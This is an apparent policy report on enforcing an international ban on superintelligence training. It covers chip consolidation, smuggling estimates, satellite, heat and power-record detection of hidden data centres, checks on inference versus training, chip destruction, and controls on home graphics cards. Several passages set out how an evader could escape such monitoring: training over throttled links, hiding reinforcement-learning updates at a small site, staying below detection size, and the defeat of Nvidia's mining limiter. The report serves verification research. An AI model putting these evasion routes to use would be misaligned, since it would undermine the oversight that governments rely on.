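| 1 | never | 32 years |

The deadlines roughly match the time each cluster would need to complete a prohibited run. Governments would therefore reach most clusters around the time they became dangerous, provided that 10^24 FLOP was still a safe limit. Most chips are in a few very large clusters, so inspectors would be monitoring most of the computing power within days, even though reaching most clusters would take much longer.

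The treaty text is stricter than its appendix, requiring states to declare and consolidate every cluster, including the smallest, within 120 days. The appendix's staged approach seems more realistic, but it would give states more time to hide chips. To shorten the search for chips, the proposal recommends that governments start monitoring clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement takes effect, and prepare sites that can receive chips from elsewhere.

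Large sites have obvious physical signs. For clusters of 16 to 100 chips, the drafters rate mandatory reporting, payments to owners, sting operations and black-market monitoring as the most useful domestic tools. In a sting, for instance, police could pose as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips. Scher is confident about finding large data centres but says it is "sort of unclear" whether governments could find the small ones.

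### Paying the owners

Governments could buy the chips, or let owners keep them and offer cheap electricity at a monitored site. They could also pay a reduced price for broken chips so that nobody repairs them. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation.

Consolidation need not cost much, because large companies would keep their chips and buildings. Buying the whole stock of 22 million H100-equivalents would cost about $570 billion at the H100's 2025 price, or about $250 billion at the price-performance of Nvidia's newer GB300. Neither sum includes the data centres or the owners' lost business, and both would be about twice as large for the stock of autumn 2026.

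Payments might also bring out smuggled chips, but only if owners could hand them in without having to explain where they got them.

### Smuggled chips and mutual distrust

Smuggling shows how many chips can escape controls that a powerful government is trying to enforce. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China for several years, but Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025. At the upper figure, most of China's AI computing power would have been smuggled. Scher and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million H100s. Epoch AI is uncertain how much smuggling goes undetected and how many of the chips reported missing reached China.

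The 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese buyers do not include smuggled ones. Sales records would lead inspectors to a smuggled chip's first buyer, which may be a trading company in another country. If the median estimate of their number is right, the smuggled chips would fill about 41,000 clusters of 16. In one place, they could perform 10^28 FLOP in about six months.

Epoch AI's ownership data are also incomplete outside China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace most of the chips with smaller and unknown owners, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They take this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. But the missing chips probably belong to many owners, most of whom have nothing to do with superintelligence.

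A government that hides chips on purpose is a harder problem. In his talk, Scher describes a situation in which China says it has told its citizens to hand over their chips, and the United States has no way of knowing whether they did. He wants foreign inspectors to check each country's search but admits this would be hard.

The draft treaty would let inspectors sample sales records and interview staff, and would provide protected channels for whistleblowers. The stated rationale is that even a secret government project probably bought its chips through ordinary suppliers at some point. That argument is weaker for a project supplied by smugglers or, in China, by Huawei, whose production foreign governments cannot easily count.

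Under the draft, a state that suspects a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection, which the other side must accept at short notice. But the Executive Council must approve these inspections, and the draft requires it to act by consensus. The Council's first members would be the United States and China, so if the consensus rule covers challenge inspections, either country could block one on its own territory.

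Military and intelligence data centres are another source of distrust. The draft allows sensitive sites to give foreign inspectors less physical access and rely more on automatic monitoring. Neither government would be likely to sign without this exception, but it would leave each with some large clusters that the other could not examine closely. The drafters admit that other states might see the difference in treatment as unfair.

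Chip records made before a ban would help, because governments have less reason to falsify them. If Anyone Builds It recommends that states start tracking chips internationally now, even if they are not yet convinced that superintelligence is dangerous.

### Allowing only existing models to run

Once the chips are in monitored sites, inspectors can check what owners do with them. MIRI's treaty would let companies keep running existing models, which would preserve most of what the chips do today, including chatbots and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Google and Meta.

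The simplest way to let chips run models while hindering training is to slow the links between groups of chips. Groups that train a model together must exchange corrections for every weight, while groups that only answer questions need to send and receive little more than the text of the questions and answers. Scher gives the example of groups of 64 chips with very limited bandwidth between groups.

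Suppose inspectors limited each group to one megabyte per second, enough for about 250,000 tokens a second at four bytes each. Training DeepSeek-V3 the standard way would be hopeless, because each exchange would take about two months and the run needed 235,000 of them. But methods for training over the internet need far less traffic. If groups exchanged updates only once every 500 batches and compressed them 146-fold, as separate experiments have done, all the exchanges would take about 200 days. Nobody has combined these savings on such a large model, and the trained model might be worse. Still, a limit strict enough to stop training with the methods of 2020 might not stop it with those of 2026.

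A group of 64 H100s could also train a model without contacting any other group. It would reach 10^24 FLOP in about six months, so slow links between groups are not enough to enforce MIRI's training limit.

Reinforcement learning is another weakness, because most of the chip time goes to having the model attempt problems, which looks much like answering users' questions. A developer could generate the attempts on declared chips and adjust the model's weights at a small hidden site.

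Inspectors could catch some of this by rerunning a sample of the work. The owner declares which model produced which answers, and inspectors repeat some of them on their own chips. If a fraction f of the declared work is false and inspectors check n pieces at random, then:

chance of catching at least one false piece = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the declared pieces of work are false, checking 300 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false piece. Inspectors would also have to check that the declared work accounts for nearly all the time the chips were running. Otherwise an owner could declare some work truthfully and leave out the rest.

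Scher says this kind of verification is early-stage research and researchers do not yet know which method will work. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors on site at first, who could also limit the chips' speed or the number formats they use.

All these checks assume the existing models are safe to run. In August 2025 Scher thought they were, because he knew of no dangerous model. Claude now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, so that assumption is weaker. If running a model could help build superintelligence, inspectors would have to judge what the model was working on, which is much harder than telling whether chips are training a model or running one.

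### Switching chips off

If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, MIRI's draft would require the owner to switch the chips off until inspectors could tell. Inspectors would confirm that the chips stayed off, which is far easier than checking what chips are computing, because a chip without power cannot train anything. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals for similar work.

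Koopmanschap and Barten treat a full shutdown as the last resort that makes the whole system reliable. If all the chips are in a few monitored buildings, the operator can cut the power to each building from one place. The owners would lose all use of the chips, including for work unrelated to superintelligence, such as the weather simulations that some AI chips run.

Switched-off chips remain a breakout risk. A government that expelled the inspectors could restart them, perhaps within days, and would then need the same computing time as before. Inspectors could add a delay by removing the cables between machines and storing them abroad, so that the government would have to find replacements first.

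### Destroying the chips

Destroying chips is the only option that lengthens the computation itself, because a state that broke the ban would first have to make new chips. Scher and colleagues' estimate of a decade or more depends on this, and *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that even a technologically advanced country would need about as long to copy the supply chain. Arms control offers some precedent. States declared 97 chemical weapons factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and inspectors have confirmed that most were destroyed.

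The estimate of a decade depends on dismantling the factories as well as destroying the chips. At the 2026 growth rate, chip makers take about nine months to produce as much computing power as the whole existing stock. If governments destroyed the stock but left the factories open, a state that controlled the factories' output could replace it in less than a year.

Destroying chips also works only if nearly all of them are found. A state that destroyed its declared chips but kept 660,000 hidden ones would still need only about six months to perform 10^28 FLOP. Those hidden chips would be more valuable than before, because honest states would have nothing to train a competing model on.

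Finally, the estimate assumes that algorithms don't improve. If they kept improving at the historical pace, a single gaming card would be enough to build superintelligence after about 11 years, so a state that spent a decade rebuilding a chip industry would have wasted its money. Destroying chips would add the most time if governments also stopped most AI research.

MIRI still chose to keep the chips running under inspection, since its drafters trust monitoring and want to keep the benefits of existing AI. Continued use also gives states a reason to join, because only members could own AI chips or the factories that make them. The drafters acknowledge that critics may find this too risky and that they may not have struck the best balance of costs and benefits.

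Governments could also destroy part of the stock. The case for decommissioning has become stronger since the draft appeared in 2025, because the stock has roughly doubled, halving the time a breakout would take. If the United States and China each kept 320,000 H100-equivalents, each would need about a year for a run of 10^28 FLOP, and both could still run existing models. Based on the stock at the end of 2025, the United States would have to give up about 98% of its chips and China about 85%. That would be hard to negotiate, since American companies paid for most of the chips and the United States would lose its lead.

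## How small a hidden facility inspectors can find

Governments can register, inspect or destroy only the chips they know about. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten tried to work out how small a hidden site would have to be for inspectors to miss it.

The starting principle is that any computing power large enough to break an agreement must be monitored. Governments therefore have to keep owners from misusing monitored chips, keep new chips from escaping monitoring, and find the chips that owners hid when the agreement began. Each measure has an enforcement breaking point. For example, if analysts can recognise a data centre in satellite images only when it draws more than 10 megawatts, the breaking point of satellite monitoring is 10 megawatts.

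### Why the search fails first

Monitoring known chips costs more as thresholds fall, because the rules cover more sites, but each site is not much harder to monitor. Inspectors check each chip separately, and in the worst case they can have the power cut, which works as well for 100 chips as for 100,000. This assumes that the rules cover only specialised AI chips. Inspectors would also need a way to check chips without built-in security features. They could perhaps measure the chips' power use and network traffic from outside, but it is unclear whether that would work for every chip.

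Tracking new chips also remains effective, because inspectors can follow a chip from the factory to a monitored building whatever the threshold is. Thefts in transit would matter more if a thief needed fewer chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten see no cluster size at which tracking would stop working.

Inspectors searching for hidden chips have no address or owner to start from. A smaller site looks more like an ordinary building, and there are more buildings it could be mistaken for. If no new chips leak out, governments have to search only once, at the start, but that search may not be good enough later. If the compute needed to build superintelligence falls a hundredfold, a cluster that inspectors could safely have missed in the first year becomes large enough to matter.

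The published proposals deal mostly with chips that aren't hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight of the proposals and found 15 kinds for controlling monitored chips, 11 for tracking new chips and 8 for finding hidden chips. The plans by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues include none of the 8 kinds for finding hidden chips.

### What a data centre looks like from above

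Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is usually outside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how its researchers catalogue large data centres, lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, so normally only very big buildings have them. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. The chips would fit in about 2,000 square metres, and a row of cooling towers next to a building that small would look odd.

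A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents would more likely use air-cooled chillers, the long metal boxes found on the roofs of hospitals, hotels and mid-size offices. A facility with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling units look like the packaged air conditioners on 43% of American commercial buildings.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | Typical cooling | Data centres worldwide with at least that power |
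|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | roughly 1,325 to 30,000 |
| 100 | 100 kW | ordinary air conditioners | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The top and bottom counts come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who thought the top count was probably too low because they lacked data on Chinese sites and on companies' own data centres. Nobody has counted the middle size, so Koopmanschap and Barten infer a range for it from the other two counts.

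The best test of these signs used a small sample. A program that the researcher Joshua Clymer built to find data centres in satellite images recognised every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are weak evidence about small sites, since a program that could find half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The result also doesn't include false alarms, which determine how many buildings that aren't data centres inspectors would have to visit.

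The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a trained imagery analyst, is more sceptical. It says that finding even sites of 50 to 100 megawatts and above from scratch may not be feasible, because the buildings can look too generic, and it describes automated detection as still mostly conceptual. Satellite images work better for watching a site that analysts already know about. For example, they showed that the foundations of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates were unfinished about two weeks before the builder announced that the steel structures were complete.

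Clymer's result is compatible with this, because recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than searching a whole country for one. Epoch AI's searches often begin with a tip. For example, after the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers found the buildings by searching satellite images of one county. They also note that standard Amazon data centres can house tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside, though they expect this design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

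Epoch AI now estimates that its catalogue covers 46% of the world's AI computing power (90% interval: 30% to 79%), well above the earlier figure of 15% of chips. The catalogue still misses many sites below 100 megawatts, although Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to be able to find sites as small as 10 megawatts. But Epoch AI covers the largest sites first, so its gaps are weak evidence of what a determined government could find.

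### Heat and electricity

Analysts could also look for a data centre's heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) calls infrared imaging particularly promising and suggests that inspectors could convert a site's energy use into a rough FLOP total. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that a data centre also stays at nearly the same temperature all day because its chips run constantly. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 takes heat images with pixels 3.5 metres across, probably fine enough to show useful details of a building. The Federation of American Scientists lists testing such images on data centres as future work.

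Electricity companies' records show a similar pattern. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data centre's use is nearly flat. Many other customers also have flat use, including smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospitals. American officials have also identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, which draw about 75 megawatts each on average. At 1 megawatt, customers with flat use also include hotels, supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses, and at 100 kilowatts there are millions of them in the United States alone.

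Inspectors eventually have to visit the candidate sites. If they visited ten a day, they would need about four months to cover all the data centres above 10 megawatts, using the largest estimate of how many exist. They would need more than eight years for 30,000 sites and about 270 years for a million.

Combining methods helps where each works fairly well. If the methods fail independently of one another, then:

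chance of finding a site = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Two independent detection methods that each find 60% of sites would together find 84%, but two that each find 5% would find only about 10%. Heat and electricity use both fall as a site gets smaller, so satellites and power records become less useful at the same time. Instruments that pick up vibration or noise have to be near the site, so they can confirm a suspicion but not search a country. Intercepting communications would also reveal little, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building.

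### How firm the 10-megawatt limit is

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if owners make no effort to hide, sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable, and detection gets much harder below that. They can't rule out that a determined evader could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

The 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public images. That analysis shows that sites of that size can be detected, but inspectors may be able to find smaller ones with more effort. Intelligence agencies may already have better methods than any that have been published, but outsiders have little evidence to judge by. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended that the agencies "develop and operationalize" ways of monitoring AI computing power without the monitored country's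 cooperation. This suggests, though only indirectly, that the agencies don't yet have a mature system.

The limit is on power use, so the computing capacity that could stay hidden would grow as chips became more efficient. If efficiency improved by 30% to 40% each year, a 10-megawatt site equipped five years from now would hold 37,000 to 54,000 H100-equivalents. An evader with only the chips hidden at the start would not benefit, so hidden capacity would grow this way mainly if new chips leaked out or a ban failed to stop their development.

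### Informants and paper trails

Below 10 megawatts, inspectors would depend mostly on people and documents. Sales records can usually identify the company that bought a chip, but not necessarily the building where it is. Permits and staff can help inspectors find the building. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) also suggest using the records of firms that supply data centres with the many specialised parts they need besides chips. They expect inspectors to struggle with well-hidden sites, but think whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still work when developers use small clusters.

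Records of who has held each chip don't depend on the size of the cluster. Whistleblowing does, because a small site needs fewer people. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each person who knows about a secret site has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year:

chance of at least one report = 1 − 0.98^(number of people)

With 200 people, the chance that someone reports the facility is 98% a year. With 10 it is 18%, and with 3 it is 6%. People in a small group would also probably know one another well, which might make each of them less likely to report it. Spreading a training run over many small sites would raise the number of people again, which is one reason MIRI thinks it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep such an operation secret.

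Governments can make reporting more likely. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial fraud 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. It also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. An international judge could approve search warrants. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent for surprise visits. Under it, states have no right to refuse a short-notice inspection, but no state has ever requested one.

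Scher still expects AI projects to be harder to find than secret weapons programmes, because their chips and data centres are the only parts with a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips. He calls clusters of about 8 H100s "effectively undetectable", meaning he knows of no method that could reliably find all of them, but he did not analyse the question in detail.

### What this means for a falling threshold

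MIRI's draft treaty sets its cluster threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, about 1/600 the size of the smallest sites that analysts can reliably find from outside. A cluster that size draws about 16 kilowatts, roughly as much as two home chargers for electric cars. Enforcing the threshold therefore depends on owners declaring their chips, on registers and sales records, and on informants. Scher and colleagues also propose satellites and power monitoring, but these would help mainly with the largest undeclared sites.

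That is enough as long as only large sites are dangerous. The next table gives estimates of how long until a hidden site of each size could train a superintelligence in a year-long run. It again uses the illustrative requirement of 10^28 FLOP and assumes that the evader never gets better chips.

| Hidden site (H100-equivalents) | FLOP in a year | Requirement falls 3× a year | Requirement falls 1.5× a year |
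|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3×10^27 | 1 year | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 3×10^26 | 3 years | 8.5 years |
| 1,000 | 3×10^25 | 5 years | 14 years |
| 100 | 3×10^24 | 7 years | 20 years |
| 16 | 5×10^23 | 9 years | 24 years |

On these assumptions, governments could rely on satellites for about three years at the historical pace of progress, and eight or nine if a ban slowed it. If a determined evader could hide 100,000 chips, governments would have between one and three years. After that they would need to rely on informants and records, which are harder for a rival state to check. American analysts can study satellite images of China without its cooperation, but they need that cooperation to read electricity records or interview staff. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would verify each other's searches.

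No method would give either government certainty, so each would have to decide how much doubt it could accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same choice in 1963, when they could not agree on how many inspections a nuclear test ban required. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the numbers both sides proposed were political rather than technical judgements. The final treaty did not ban underground tests, which would have required intrusive inspections. A compute ban could similarly exempt small clusters, but only until the compute needed to build superintelligence fell far enough for one of them to provide it.

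Koopmanschap and Barten consider only specialised AI chips and leave consumer graphics cards to later research. Even a search that found every specialised AI chip could therefore miss a room of consumer graphics cards whose combined computing power exceeds the treaty's limit.

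## Extending limits to personal computers

Scher and colleagues warn that if algorithms keep improving at the historical rate, widespread consumer computers "would eventually become dangerous" and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. They think monitoring people's own machines would be wrong, and perhaps impossible, so their treaty's only plan for home computers is to restrict research, in the hope that home training never becomes dangerous. If it did, governments would have to let the ban lapse or extend it to machines in people's homes.

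### Running a model at home and training one

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that could run on a single gaming card, the RTX 5090, were as good as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released in April 2025, scored 42 on the Artificial Analysis index, where OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 43 seven months before. Epoch AI warns that the real gap may be somewhat longer because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

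Epoch AI does not seem to have updated this figure, but small models have kept improving. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* describes a Qwen model from April 2026 that scored 46 on the index. With its numbers shortened to 4 bits, the model takes up 15 GB, about half the memory of an RTX 5090. (The 46 and the 42 are not comparable because Artificial Analysis has changed its tests.) According to Epoch AI, the strongest open models, many of them too big for a home card, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

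Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that any frontier capability will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

These figures are for running models. Training Qwen3-30B-A3B took about 7.8×10^23 FLOP, which would take one RTX 5090 roughly 250 years. People can use such a model at home only because a company with a data centre trained it and published the weights. If a ban stopped companies from training better models, home computers would eventually be able to run the best published model, but there would be no better ones to run after that.

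The short lag would still matter if a company had published a dangerous model before the ban began. Governments would then have to control what people run at home, because a limit on training would come too late. People can also modify a published model by fine-tuning it, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for the original training. A fine-tuning run that used 0.1% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's training compute would take about three months on one gaming card.

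*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) gives another reason to expect powerful AI on small machines. Its model assumes diminishing returns to compute, so the advantage of very large models over small ones shrinks over time. If so, limiting total compute may not keep frontier capabilities from spreading everywhere, and governments would need to monitor far more or regulate data, algorithms and research instead. The argument is weaker for superintelligence, because a small difference in benchmark scores could correspond to a large difference in what a system can do.

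### The range of controls

Controls on personal computers could range from recording who buys graphics cards to monitoring everyone all the time.

| Control | What it could detect | Who would hold the data | What it would cover | What is known of its reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase limits and a register | unusual purchases, but not how people use the cards | shops and a national agency | new cards, and older ones if owners register them | misses resale and groups of buyers |
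| Factory limits on memory or links | nothing, but it makes some uses impractical | nobody | new cards from makers that comply | a similar limit on mining lasted about 15 months |
| Licences that chips must renew | chips whose owners stop renewing | whoever issues the licences | new cards only | no working version for AI chips |
| Approved software only | programs without approval | whoever approves programs | new cards; iPhones and consoles already work this way | good for finished apps, poor for programming tools |
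| Scanning on the device | activity that looks like training | software companies, then the authorities | any computer that installs the scanner | untested on home computers |
| General surveillance | what people do, on and off their computers | the state | everyone | no country has tried it on the scale required |

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), computer scientist Samar Ansari rates 20 mechanisms, including many of the underlying technologies, on a four-level scale from usable today to speculative. The ratings mostly concern data centres, where a company is responsible for the chips and inspectors can visit. Graphics cards in home computers would be harder to control, because there are far more of them and owners can tamper with them in private.

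### Limits on buying and building cards

Purchase limits have a precedent in drug control. Since 2006, American pharmacies have had to limit sales of pseudoephedrine, an ingredient of methamphetamine, and record each buyer. Home laboratories became rarer at first, then more common again as organisers sent groups of people to each buy the legal amount.

Graphics cards would probably follow the same pattern. It takes 38 RTX 5090s to reach the speed limit in MIRI's draft treaty, so if each person could buy two, 19 buyers could reach it together. A register would make such a group easier to find. Ansari expects registers of AI chips to be feasible soon, partly because fewer than two dozen factories could make chips finer than 14 nanometres as of 2023. But more than 100 million computers already contain an Nvidia RTX card, and owners sell these cards second-hand without reporting the sales.

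A register of graphics card owners is useful only while a dangerous run needs many cards. Once one card is enough, even a complete register would give an agency millions of names and no reason to suspect any one of them.

Limits set at the factory would not require collecting data. Manufacturers could give consumer cards less memory, or slow the links between cards so that owners could not easily combine them into a cluster. Ansari describes an American proposal to limit links between AI chips to less than one gigabyte per second outside an approved group. He calls limits built into the chip speculative, and notes that nobody has worked out which speed would prevent frontier training and still allow ordinary scientific computing. A limit on link speed also becomes less useful every year as methods of training over slow links improve, and it would not restrict what someone can do with a single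 card.

A memory limit would affect single cards too, by restricting the size of the model that each could train or run. The limit might help if somebody had already published a dangerous model, but it would also make the cards worse for video editing and some games.

Nvidia tried a more selective limit in February 2021, when people were buying its gaming cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The company made the new RTX 3060 detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed, and a few months later it extended the limiter to other cards. In March 2021 Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. By May 2022, a company that sold mining software had restored full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, and Nvidia then dropped the limiter.

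Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining was tried under better conditions than a limiter on AI training would face, because Nvidia controlled the chip, its firmware and its drivers, and had to recognise only one well-known calculation. However, removing the limiter broke no law in most places, and thousands of miners could make money by doing so. Criminal penalties would deter most people from tampering with a card, but a ban on superintelligence could fail if even one person did it.

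### Licences and approved software

A chip could also require a licence that has to be renewed. In one design that Ansari describes, thousands of tiny circuits spread across the chip each hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until it receives a new licence, a signed message that the circuits can check. Ten thousand of these circuits would occupy less than 1% of an H100. In a second design, a chip with an expired licence slows to 1% of its normal speed.

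Whoever issued the licences would learn which chips were active, but would not need to know what they were computing. Researchers estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that it would take another four years for enough of the chips to be in use. So even if work began today, the controls would take five and a half to eight years to be in place. On the report's illustrative estimate, a gaming card could train a superintelligence a few years after that at the historical pace, but before the controls were in place at the catch-up pace.

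The issuer could also switch off any card, including those in other countries. Ansari thinks the main obstacle to this power is political, because many states would refuse to depend on a foreign government for the right to use their own computers.

The United States faced a similar objection over the Clipper chip. In 1993 the White House proposed that phones encrypt calls with this chip, while two federal agencies held keys that would let police listen in with legal authorisation. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption and shut the police out. Civil-liberties groups and much of the computer industry opposed the chip, and foreign buyers had little reason to want a phone that American police could listen to. The government had given up on it by 1996. Adoption was voluntary, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen if every chip maker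 had to comply.

iPhones and games consoles normally run only programs that their makers have signed, and most owners never notice. Some supporters of a ban therefore think governments could apply the same restriction to powerful AI chips, perhaps any that cost more than $1,000, without changing most people's lives. Each chip would check the signatures itself, so whoever approved the programs would learn little about the people using them.

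Having an authority approve software works well for finished products such as games but badly for programming tools, because a tool that can train a model to recognise birds can also train a language model. Approving the tool would allow both uses. If the authority rejected such tools, students, scientists and small companies would need permission to write ordinary programs for their own computers. The authority could also suppress software for political reasons.

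Supporters of extending the limits to personal computers would exempt ordinary processors, so people could still write and run whatever they liked on them. A fast desktop processor without a graphics card performs roughly 10^12 FLOP/s, about a hundredth of what an RTX 5090 achieves in training. Being a hundred times slower delays the date at which a home computer is enough to build superintelligence by 3.3 years at the historical pace of progress, or by 10 years if a ban slows progress. After that, the exempt processors could be used to build it too.

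### Scanning for forbidden training

Software on each computer could instead look for signs of training and report them. In August 2021, Apple announced a similar system for detecting images of child sexual abuse. iPhones would have compared photos being uploaded to iCloud with a list of known images. Apple would have reviewed an account after about 30 matches, and claimed that the chance of wrongly flagging an account was less than one in a trillion per year.

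Within weeks, researchers had created harmless-looking images that the matching software mistook for other images. Security experts and civil-liberties groups also warned that governments would demand searches for other material. Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. It later explained that scanning everyone's private data would create new openings for thieves and could lead to much broader surveillance.

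The European Commission proposed a wider scheme in May 2022. It would have let authorities order messaging services, including encrypted ones, to search for known and new child abuse images and for attempts to groom children. A new EU centre would have received the reports. Hundreds of scientists signed open letters warning about false alarms and damage to encryption. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to exclude encrypted messages. Member states' governments argued for years before agreeing in November 2025 on a version without compulsory scanning.

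Both schemes failed because the public and many politicians would not accept scanning on private devices, not because scanning was technically impossible. They objected even though the target was a crime that almost everybody condemns. Detecting forbidden AI training would also be harder than Apple's task, because Apple's scheme looked for copies of known images, whereas a training scanner would have to recognise a kind of activity without a list to match against.

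The best published result for recognising AI training comes from data centres whose owners had no reason to hide anything. Ansari cites software that identified training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signs such as power consumption, network traffic and how heavily the chips were used. Nobody has systematically tested the method against people who try to disguise their work, and it becomes less accurate when a run is spread over several providers.

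Even the same accuracy would be far too low for home computers, because almost all of their owners would be innocent. If a share p of computers is training something forbidden, the scanner catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the others:

share of alarms that are real = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose 1,000 of 100 million computers are used to break the rules, and the scanner catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of compliant computers. It would raise about 5 million false alarms and 950 real ones, so about one alarm in 5,000 would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one compliant computer in 100,000. Many owners would also be legally running AI models or doing small-scale training, which would produce more false alarms than ordinary office work.

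### Bostrom's argument for surveillance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) whether such drastic measures could ever be necessary. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials. Bostrom's argument covers technology in general. Applied to superintelligence on home computers, it has six steps.

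1. *If research continues, a small group will eventually be able to cause a catastrophe.* Bostrom does not claim to know this, but he thinks there is no good reason to rule it out. Civilisation's survival so far is weak evidence against it, since nuclear weapons could easily have been simpler to make. In the case of AI, this step depends on how little compute a superintelligence needs, which nobody knows. It also depends on research continuing, which a ban might prevent.

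2. *Somebody would do it.* Among billions of people, a few would want to cause mass destruction, and some of them would have the means. Critics can reply that people with that wish rarely have the skill or the patience. For AI the step is easier to accept, because the builder would not have to want any harm. Someone who sincerely thought their own system was safe would be enough.

3. *Punishment afterwards would not help.* If superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes, the authorities would have to stop every attempt before it succeeded. People who expect a first superintelligence to be controllable can reject this step, and they have little reason to support a ban in the first place.

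4. *Milder measures would miss some attempts.* Governments could restrict materials or research, or try to reduce the number of people with destructive motives. Bostrom doubts that any of these would be reliable enough on its own. This is the step that supporters of a long ban have the best grounds to dispute. Nuclear arms control works without watching everyone because it controls uranium, and restrictions on research and chips might likewise keep dangerous training out of people's homes.

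5. *Extensive surveillance would catch them.* Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones. Software would analyse the recordings and alert officers to anything suspicious. But the cameras would show only a person at a computer, and the software would still have to work out what the computer was doing. States would all have to take part, which is why Bostrom pairs surveillance with effective global government.

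6. *The dangers of surveillance would be smaller than those of the catastrophe.* Bostrom himself warns that such a system could make a dictatorship almost impossible to remove. He mentions that states could prepare it without switching it on, but acknowledges that a finished system would itself be a risk. If a permanent tyranny would be nearly as bad as extinction, the argument fails at this step even if the first five are correct.

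The fifth step also requires very high reliability. If 100 million people had a capable computer and one in ten million of them tried to train a superintelligence in a given year, there would be ten attempts a year. A system that stopped 99.9% of attempts would still have about a 26% chance of missing at least one within 30 years. As of 2026, no police force comes close to stopping 99.9% of attempts at any crime.

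The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would involve a smaller version of the sixth step, because it would track chips and AI researchers. They accept that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that an uncontrolled race would be worse because a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligence. As safeguards, they propose narrow legal powers and control by several states, which seem easier to apply to thousands of researchers than to everyone who owns a computer.

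### Using the delay to build better hardware

Some supporters of a ban think governments could prevent superintelligence on home computers without surveilling their owners. They expect that home computers would take decades to become dangerous if governments also stopped progress in algorithms and chips. Governments could use that time to develop hardware that blocks dangerous computations without reporting users' other activity, and people would gradually replace their old machines with it.

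The most detailed design is for data centres. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, which reads all the data and instructions that pass in or out. This guarantee processor could confirm, for example, that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. Opening the case would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

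The same processor could also enforce rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it might require an update every few months and block the chip if the owner did not install one. That would let governments lower a limit quickly as algorithms improved. Either the owner or a large group of states could control the rules. Petrie and colleagues prefer approval by several major states, so that no government could use the rules against its own opponents. A version of the processor that only confirmed claims would give governments no new power to compel anyone.

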